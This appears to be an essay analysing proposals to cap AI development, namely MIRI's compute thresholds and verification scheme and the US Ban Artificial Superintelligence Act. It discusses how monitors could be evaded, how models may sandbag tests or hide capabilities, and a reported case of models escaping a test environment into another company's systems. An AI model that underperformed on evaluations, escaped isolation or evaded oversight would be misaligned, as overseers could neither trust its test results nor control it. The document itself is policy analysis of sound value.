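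### Where the number comes from

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how its staff chose 10^24 FLOP. They wanted people to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows how much compute that allows, so the figure is not a calculated point at which AI becomes dangerous.

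Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as training compute grows. Companies use these "scaling laws", the best forecasting method available, to estimate from small experiments how well a large model will predict text. But the size of the error alone does not show where to set a limit on training compute. Somebody would first have to connect it to scores on a test of ability, and then show that the test reflects what the model can do in the real world.

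The regularity also holds only while training methods and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI suggests that reliable predictions might become possible once a halt had effectively stopped that improvement. Governments would therefore have to choose the first limit before they had such predictions to guide them.

MIRI describes adopting its thresholds as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train ASI with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins. It would also be a gamble that secret research will not make it possible to train ASI with 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody checks training runs.

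Two other considerations pushed the choice toward a low limit. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, which suggested that some dangerous abilities might be close. MIRI also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and by then the same compute would produce a more capable model.

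A high compute threshold is easier to monitor than a low one, because 100,000 chips on a 10^26 FLOP run are much easier to notice than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 FLOP run. MIRI gave this advantage little weight, though it did set the threshold for approval high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

Where the limit is set also depends on its purpose. Someone worried about job losses might want it low enough that no new model surpasses the existing ones. MIRI aims to prevent ASI and hopes the dangerous level is well above today's best models. It keeps the limit below those models only as a precaution.

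Aguirre, by contrast, chose 10^27 operations because it was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. Keep the Future Human adds that a higher or lower number might be justified as people learn more about how capability grows with compute. MIRI and Aguirre both started from existing models, but MIRI set its limit below the largest of them and Aguirre set his above. Miotti and MIRI chose the same number two years apart, although training methods had improved in between. The numbers are judgements about how much risk to accept, since a calculation based on the danger itself would be unlikely to give these results.

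### Whether compute is a good enough measure

Critics of compute limits object that the number of training operations (FLOP) is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. MIRI concedes much of this and cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, among others, on the main problems. Better data or algorithms can make a model more capable than one trained with more FLOP. Researchers understand the effect of compute fairly well for initial training, but much less well for post-training or for the computation a model uses while answering a question. The rules for counting operations are also still unsettled.

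Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), support using thresholds to pick out models that might be risky. Regulators would then examine those models with tests and risk assessments, and the results would help them decide what precautions to require. Heim and Koessler also recommend updating the thresholds over time and combining them with other measures. Wrongly flagging a harmless model has minor consequences under this approach because the model only has to be examined, whereas a cap would prohibit anyone from training it.

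Supporters of a compute cap argue that a wide enough margin can make up for compute being a crude measure of capability. MIRI would have preferred to limit capability, but it settled for compute because a developer knows how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts.

This reply is sound as far as enforcement goes, but the margin would also restrict many companies and universities that have no prospect of building ASI, because a training run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to train another DeepSeek-V3, even though MIRI believes that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

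A higher limit avoids most of that drawback but prevents less. Aguirre describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Keep the Future Human calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool" that is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. Aguirre relies on his cap mainly to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence. For systems below the cap, he proposes strict legal liability, licences and safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use).

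Aguirre's cap avoids the objection that no standard exists for judging safety, but only above 10^27 FLOP. The objection still applies to powerful systems below the cap, because an authority would have to judge their safety cases. MIRI's lower limit leaves fewer such systems to assess.

### What inspectors can and cannot verify

Inspectors first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find from its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding one to become quite difficult below 100. For small sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians who build data centres. MIRI admits that clusters near the 16-chip line probably can't be monitored reliably.

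That gap is serious because, on the same assumptions as before, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. But the margin helps here too. If MIRI is right that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would not be dangerous with current methods, a single breach would not be a catastrophe. The same site would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A low limit therefore gives inspectors time to find a secret project before it gets far beyond the models people already use, unless its researchers also find much better methods.

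At a declared site, inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing, mainly whether they are training a new model or running an old one, which the draft permits. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than running a model does, so inspectors could insist on cables that are too slow for training but fast enough for running models. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and require the operator to declare each job. They could then repeat some of the jobs to check the declarations.

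Scher and colleagues say the technology for such checks is at an early stage, and expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. If inspectors still could not be confident, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would only have to confirm that they stayed off. Military and intelligence data centres are harder to check because few governments would welcome foreign inspectors there. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at these sites, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might look unfair to other countries.

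Inspectors cannot yet rely on the chips to report on themselves. Aguirre is the more optimistic about this, and Keep the Future Human argues that the relevant chips already have what a first version of the system needs. It compares them to mobile phones, which can block unapproved software and lock themselves after a theft. A chip might stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its permission, or might connect only to approved chips. It could also prove its rough location by replying to a signal with a secret key. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

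Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that their owners could exploit. They cite a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to build mechanisms able to resist a capable government that would face major consequences if caught cheating. Less secure versions might be ready within months. By late 2025 they knew of no significant progress.

Part of this disagreement comes from the different limits. Aguirre would apply his stricter hardware checks to clusters of at least about 1,000 H100s, and he expects that a handful of large companies could do most of the work. MIRI's inspectors would have to account for clusters as small as 17 H100s.

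Even with perfect information about training, inspectors could miss an existing model doing research that helps somebody build ASI. Scher and colleagues say such research is much harder to detect than a training run. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but MIRI also reports anecdotal evidence that AI has begun to speed up development significantly inside AI companies. If inspectors had to monitor that kind of use, they would have to look at what the models were doing and decide which of it was dangerous, as well as count operations.

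## Why a fixed compute limit does not hold capability fixed

A limit on training compute leaves developers free to get more out of each operation. They keep improving their training methods and data, so they can reach a given capability with less compute than before. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a run of C FLOP in t years' time will match a run today of

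C × g^t.

Suppose g is 3. After five years, a run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows, would match a run today of 3^5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.4 × 10^26. That is about six times the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Progress would also undermine the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, below which MIRI's inspectors would check nothing. After about 4.2 years, when 3^t reaches 100, a 10^22 FLOP run would match a 10^24 FLOP run today.

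### How fast the requirement falls

Published estimates of g range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI.

The figure of 3, which Scher and colleagues use, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024 by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI and several co-authors. They began with a scaling law that gives a model's error L in terms of its parameters N and training tokens D:

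L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that remains however large the model and its data become, and A, B, α and β are constants. The paper assumes that each year's improvements have the same effect as enlarging the model and its data, each by a fixed percentage, and it estimates those percentages from data covering 2012 to 2023.

The result covers only past progress in initial training, not post-training. It is also uncertain. Ho's later review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64 after an update to the data. Ho also concedes that the method's assumption that all laboratories are equally good at any given time is "clearly false".

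Other sources give similar figures, but not all of them measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of 3 from another research group. The estimate of 3 is based on the falling price of using models, not on the compute needed to train them.

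*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. It models capability as k × log(training compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute when methods stay the same and b is the quality of the methods. It estimates k as 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply training compute by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

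That estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also calculate that if training compute stayed constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with the 0.55 units a year that the best models gained from better methods and more compute together. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are about 0.55 units apart, so on this estimate a fixed compute limit would still allow roughly half that improvement every year.

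The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. At each of a dozen score levels, he fitted a line through the models that had used less training compute than any earlier model at that level. The median result was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using his own subjective weights was about 60-fold. Individual results ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Scher's final estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. One commenter argued that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, but still predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026.

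In his later review, Ho guesses 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and suggests that his answer might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Annual factor g | Stated range | Years until 10^22 FLOP matches today's 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (updated) | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, later review | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.0 |
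| MIRI, median | 16 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | As above | 1.1 |

MIRI's figures probably overstate how quickly a halt would lose its effect. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is reachable and can often train on the leader's outputs. Developers pursuing superintelligence would have neither advantage, because nobody has built it.

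A halt might also slow algorithmic progress by stopping training runs from growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gained between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and to a better balance between model size and data. Both help more in larger runs. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If so, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms came from larger runs. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the results were extrapolated from there to 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

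A slower rate would only delay the problem. Even if g were 2, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match a run of 10^24 FLOP today in under seven years, and MIRI thinks the halt it proposes might have to last for decades.

### Compute that a training limit does not count

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when the model runs. Reasoning models do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth as much training compute as other models to reach the same scores on science and mathematics tests.

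Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese developer Qwen, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model Qwen released about seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, roughly a tenth as much as the older one. MIRI's limit would have forbidden the older model but allowed the newer one, subject to approval. However, the newer model costs more to use because it writes much longer answers, so its developers had partly shifted the expense from training to use.

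Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this trend weakens their plan. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could make it inadequate. A limit on computing speed, such as Aguirre's, would restrict how quickly one system could produce long answers, but it would do little about tasks that need only modest computation.

Developers can also save compute by training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. MIRI's draft does not count the stronger model's compute and allows existing models to stay in use, so a developer could copy much of those models' ability into a model small enough to avoid inspection.

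Distillation mainly helps small models catch up with large ones, and does not by itself make the largest models more capable. If MIRI is right that today's best models are not yet dangerous, distilling them is not enough to produce ASI. The danger grows if governments wait, because developers could later distill every stronger model released before a halt.

### Lowering the limit each year

Governments could try to hold capability steady by dividing the limit by g every year. At g = 3, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year. The limit on unmonitored hardware would have to fall too. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years at g = 3, or in 14 months at g = 10.

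A home computer's graphics card that could sustain 10^14 operations a second would perform about 3.2 × 10^21 in a year. That would be enough to match what 10^24 operations can achieve today after a little over five years of progress at g = 3, or two and a half at g = 10. MIRI expects the dangerous level to be higher, so these figures don't estimate when home computers would become dangerous. *The Closing Window* concludes that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers at all, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

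A schedule of reductions would also fail if progress came in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the average rate. Under their draft, the head of the technical body could lower a limit immediately for thirty days, but this would help only if officials learned of the discovery. Keeping the lower limit beyond thirty days would require approval from both the United States and China.

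### Restricting research

MIRI therefore proposes restrictions to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues call these restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", but consider them necessary here. They also worry that approaches other than today's neural networks might need far less compute.

Their draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute required;
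- ways of training on scattered hardware outside monitored sites, or of evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A research division of the technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling would stay unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The technical body would also keep the list of approved training methods, which would apply only to runs above 10^22 FLOP.

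An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, restricts more. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency, however small, and all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. It was published online to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The later draft leaves more harmless work unrestricted, but officials have to decide what counts as "significantly" and "dramatically" in borderline cases.

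An optimiser is the software that decides how to adjust a model's parameters at each step of training. Suppose a new one cuts training compute by 30 per cent. The earlier draft restricts it because it improves efficiency. The later draft may allow it, since 30 per cent is hardly dramatic. But three such improvements together would reduce the compute needed to 34 per cent of the original, which is about a year's progress at g = 3. An optimiser can also be equally useful for a medical scanner and a general-purpose chatbot, so officials cannot tell from its mathematics whether the exemption for applications covers it.

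Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is harder to classify. Suppose researchers work out how a model acquires a skill, and this shows them how to discard most of its training data. The result might advance the alignment research that the halt is supposed to allow time for, but also sharply reduce the compute needed for training. The later draft restricts the result if it saves enough compute, and the exemption for applications would not obviously cover it. The researchers might not know about the saving until they had finished. Scher and colleagues anticipate accidental discoveries and would have each government set up secure channels for reporting and containing them. Someone would still have to decide how much of the work other alignment researchers could see.

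A paper on a more efficient data-centre chip is easier to judge, because both drafts restrict it whatever the size of the gain. Such a chip doesn't change the number of operations in a training run, but it uses less electricity, which makes a secret site harder to find. Papers on chips for phones or games consoles are harder to judge because, as Scher and colleagues admit, no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. Their definition can include hardware that people repurpose for AI.

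The later draft also leaves unclear whether the ban covers ways of getting better answers from a finished model, such as having it try a problem many times. The draft's restriction refers to training methods, and its definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. But the accompanying notes say that the ban must also cover algorithms for running models.

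### Whether the cap still needs only a number

On the day a compute limit begins, an inspector needs only a number to enforce it. For the limit to restrain capability for decades, governments must either lower that number until it reaches ordinary computers or decide which research to forbid. In a research ban, terms such as "dramatically" and "general cognitive capabilities" would be standards in Kaplow's sense, because officials would settle much of their meaning case by case. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in American nuclear law, which has treated information about atomic weapons as secret by default since 1946 but also relies on an agency to decide which information is covered.

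The list of approved methods comes closer to a rule. If governments froze it on the day the treaty began, inspectors could check a developer's code against the list without having to judge whether an unfamiliar method was dangerous. A frozen list would also exclude harmless improvements, and it would not stop secret training runs. Published discoveries would help those secret runs too, so MIRI wants to restrict the research itself as well as its use.

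MIRI's supporters can reply that defining forbidden research is hard, but is a different task from defining safe behaviour. To classify the optimiser, officials could have two small models trained on the same data, one with the new method and one without, and compare how much compute each needed to reach the same score. AI researchers already make measurements of this kind. Officials would not have to know either model's goals, or whether a more capable model would conceal its own.

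The transformer's results suggest that a method can save little compute in a small test and far more in a large run, and a test large enough to show this would break the cap. Officials would therefore have to forbid some methods on suspicion, and would sometimes be wrong. But wrongly forbidding a harmless method only loses research, whereas an authority that wrongly certifies a superintelligence may get no second chance. The reply therefore answers the no-standard objection, at least for research that only makes training more efficient. A cap still needs more than a number, though, and officials must still decide which capabilities are general in order to apply the exemption for narrow applications.

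## Bans defined by capability: what counts as too capable

A law that bans AI systems for what they can do stays effective as algorithms improve. A ban on AI that outperforms people in most fields applies whether the developer used 10^26 FLOP or 10^22, so officials never have to lower a compute threshold or restrict research to compensate. It also applies directly to the capability its drafters fear, whereas compute is only a proxy.

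Legislators in two countries have proposed lines of this kind. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In the same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Their bill uses a compute line for a temporary pause and a capability line for a permanent ban.

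### What the American bill would do

The Standard reports that under the House version, the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department had its staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, so a university that fine-tuned its own downloaded copy would apparently break the law. The department could lower the threshold each year to keep up with algorithmic progress, but it could presumably also raise it to cover fewer companies.

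After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains.

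The permanent ban covers superintelligence and any system with at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's modifying its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess or fund a system with any of these traits, or deploy one even inside a company.

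People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter.

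Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. The Associated Press judged the proposal unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times. Both bills were still in committee after the November elections. Unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers. Sanders intends to do so, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

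The next Congress may be friendlier to the ban. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants her party to take up the ban on its first day in control. But President Donald Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

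### Four definitions of the forbidden system

Within three weeks, the sponsors changed their description of what they would ban. Their 3 September summary defines superintelligence as a system that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government, and the release adds any system able to destroy humanity.

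The first version describes AGI more than superintelligence, because a system only has to match people at a wide range of tasks to meet it. The second is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, but a system slightly better than people in 51 per cent of domains would meet it.

Much of the first version's wording appears in an older bill, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the full text. A superintelligence under that bill must meet three conditions at once:

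- it can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, in pursuit of broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks;
- it could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The summary of 3 September kept something like the second condition and dropped the other two, which made the definition much wider. Less also depends on the definition in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which does not ban superintelligence, so nobody would go to prison because a court read it broadly. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in government testing or pay at least $1 million for each day they refused. The testers would help Congress judge whether superintelligence was likely.

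Anthony Aguirre also draws the line at a combination of traits, arguing in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, quotes later wording from Aguirre that could serve as law. It would let developers continue with narrow tools, and with systems that they can reasonably expect to stay well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Systems with more "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" would need an independent authority's agreement. Lawmakers would have to say whether "current" means the day the law passes or the day of each decision, because the limit would rise as the industry advances if it means the day of each decision.

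### Hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to the same systems. It leaves out the American bill's list of precursor traits, and including that list would change some of the results.

| System | Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Sanders and Casar, 23 September | Hawley and Blumenthal | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A superhuman protein-structure model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed as a narrow tool |
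| GPT-6 Astra | Covered if it is AGI | Depends on the tests and on which humans it must beat | Depends also on whether it could modify itself | Restricted as a frontier system |
| A model that is dangerous only after cheap modification | Covered if the change is easy | Covered only once somebody makes the change | Covered if the change is easy and produces all three traits | Depends on what the developer could reasonably expect |
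| A model that underperforms when tested | Covered only if testers can easily bring the ability out | Covered, but inspectors may not find out | Covered only if testers can easily bring the ability out | Restricted only if the developer has reason to suspect the ability |

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence far faster than a laboratory can measure it. It is superhuman at this one task, but none of the definitions in the table covers it, because each requires breadth or a threat to humanity. The precursor list requires neither, and one listed trait is the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons. Software that shows how an altered protein folds might help redesign a toxin as well as a drug. Casar has spoken warmly of the medical breakthroughs AI could bring, so he probably does not mean to ban such tools, but a court would start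 from the wording.

It is harder to tell whether the sponsors' definitions cover GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI put it on sale the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If it was, the sponsors' first definition would have covered it.

The test results don't settle the matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Marcus disputed that it was. The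 Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

A court applying any of these definitions would first have to decide whether "the system" is the model or the model with its best harness. It would then have to decide which humans Astra must match, because the definitions refer only to "human" performance. Few adults could solve even one FrontierMath problem, but a good lawyer or nurse may still do her whole job better than Astra could.

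Counting domains is no easier, because the result depends on how officials divide them. Suppose they list ten domains and a system beats people in four, including mathematics. The system is legal under a "most domains" test. If officials split mathematics into four fields and the system wins in each, it beats people in seven of thirteen domains and becomes illegal without having changed. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, was referring to this sort of difficulty when he called the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". He also warned that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". He did not explain how, but whoever draws up the list of domains could clearly manipulate the result.

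Test questions can contain errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI reissued FrontierMath, correcting errors in 42 per cent of its problems. Such errors are a nuisance for a company comparing products, but under this bill a faulty answer key could affect whether someone had committed a crime.

Astra's two scores on the puzzles also show how much a system can gain without further training, which is why the phrase "easily be modified" matters. Without it, a company could release a system just under the limit and leave its customers to add the missing part. But the phrase also makes the company responsible for every easy improvement that anyone might make, including those nobody has thought of yet. "Easily" is vague too, since a $50,000 modification is trivial for a large company and unaffordable for most hobbyists. The release of 23 September does not contain the phrase. The omission would matter less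 during the pause, when nobody could modify a system above 10^25 operations, but that ban would not cover smaller systems.

A system that does badly in a test on purpose is the hardest case to judge. A low score does not show that a system lacks an ability, because the developer may have trained it to fail, much as carmakers cheated in emissions tests, or the system may be hiding what it can do. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill treats a system's concealment of its true capabilities as "scheming behavior", an incident that government testers should look for. Testers can sometimes bring out a hidden ability by training the system further on the task. But according to Mondaq, research published by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that more capable models may break the rules of their tasks in ways that are harder to detect. Concealment could become harder to detect for the same reasons.

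The no-standard objection applies here too. To rely on a low score, an inspector must believe that the system is not deceiving her, which is a belief about its behaviour rather than its ability. She can believe this of a system too weak to deceive anyone, but for a system near the capability limit she would need a kind of assurance that nobody knows how to give. An inspector who counts the operations used in training avoids this problem, because a system cannot hide its training compute by answering questions badly.

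### Forbidding a system before anyone has built it

A developer usually learns what a system can do by training it and then testing it. A ban on deployment can be applied after the tests. But a ban on development, which both the American and the British bills contain, requires someone to forecast what the system will be able to do, because the forbidden system already exists by the time anyone has test results.

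Recent scores show how hard it is to forecast a model's capability before it is trained. The best model on ARC-AGI-3 scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. OpenAI may have had better forecasts than outsiders did, but an official deciding in March whether to allow the next training run would have had only one very low score to go on.

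The American bill would in effect leave some of this forecasting to juries. American criminal law treats people as reckless if they consciously ignore a substantial risk, so a prosecutor would have to show that an executive knew a training run had a serious chance of producing a forbidden system and went ahead anyway. Executives who studied the risk most carefully would leave the most evidence of what they knew.

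The precursor list is meant to give an earlier warning, and traits such as hacking are easier to test for than superintelligence. But today's models already have some of these traits. The sponsors' own release says they can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies are developing now. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. It is debatable whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but the word "automate" has no such qualification.

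The wording that Reason quotes is hard to read any other way, and the sponsors may partly intend this reading. Casar said in the September release that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities such as AI developing new AI in place of humans. Roll Call reported that he also told reporters it would not pause all AI systems. The two statements are compatible if he means to stop the leading models and leave the rest. In that case, the precursor list would halt AI at roughly the present frontier, and the definition of superintelligence would hardly matter, because a system would usually be illegal long before anyone had to decide whether it was superintelligent.

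The other way to avoid forecasting is to regulate inputs instead of capability. The American bill does this during the pause, when inspectors need to know only whether a run reaches 10^25 operations. Under the British bill, the government would monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that go into building superintelligence. Neither country's drafters found a way to ban building a system based on its capability alone.

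### When the line itself is a judgement of danger

The other half of the American definition, the ability to disempower humanity, does not require a list of domains. The British bill uses only this kind of test, defining superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities".

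Such a test directly targets dangerous capabilities and permits harmless ones, however advanced. Under the British wording, a system that outperformed every living scientist would be legal if it could not get the better of the government. But the wording may also cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent, such as a hacking program that could shut down the emergency services' networks but do nothing else.

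Whether a system could overpower a government also depends on the country's defences. Suppose a model can exploit a flaw in the control software of every power station in the country. If engineers repair the flaw, the model may no longer meet the definition, even though it hasn't changed. An official applying the test would have to judge the country's defences, how many copies of the system could run at once, and how people would respond to an attack. Testers can simulate parts of this, such as a break-in to a copy of a company's network, but they cannot test a complete attempt to overthrow the government.

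This judgement is still easier than certifying the system as safe, because it concerns only what the system could do. MIRI's draft treaty defines superintelligence in similar terms, but its inspectors would seldom need the definition because they enforce a numerical limit. Under the American bill, a court might have to apply the bill's definition to a particular defendant's system. Experts who disagreed about how dangerous AI is would then disagree about whether the defendant had broken the law, and a cap is supposed to avoid that kind of dispute.

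### Vague terms with a number attached

Marcus published his objections on 3 September, working from the sponsors' first account of the bill. He accepted that a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps for years, but said that a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI was too broad and would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical risks and neglected current ones.

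The later documents weaken some of Marcus's criticism. "Exceeds" across "most domains" is narrower than "match or exceed" across a broad range, and the precursor list covers hacking, which AI models have already done. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the same list makes the bill broader in practice than the definition Marcus criticised, and the later documents don't address his objection about benchmarks.

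A supporter of the bill could reply that laws often combine a vague term with a number. American merger law forbids mergers that may "substantially" lessen competition, but does not define that word. Companies can still plan around it, because generally only deals above a certain dollar value must be reported in advance, and the government revises that value every year. The number determines who must report and wait, and officials and courts then apply the vague term to the few cases that matter. The figure of 10^25 operations could do the same for AI, and the department could publish tests that make "most domains" more definite over time.

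This argument is a good defence of the pause and the approval process after it, but a weaker one of the criminal penalties. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a prison term of up to 20 years would make judges look closely at the phrase "most domains". Courts also have more than a century of merger cases to draw on, but no rulings on whether a machine was superintelligent.

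Mistakes are also easier to correct in merger law. If officials wrongly approve a merger, they can sue to break the company up years later. The American AI bill would similarly have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built. But under the bill's definition, such a system might be able to overthrow the government trying to destroy it.

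## What a cap still allows, and what would end it

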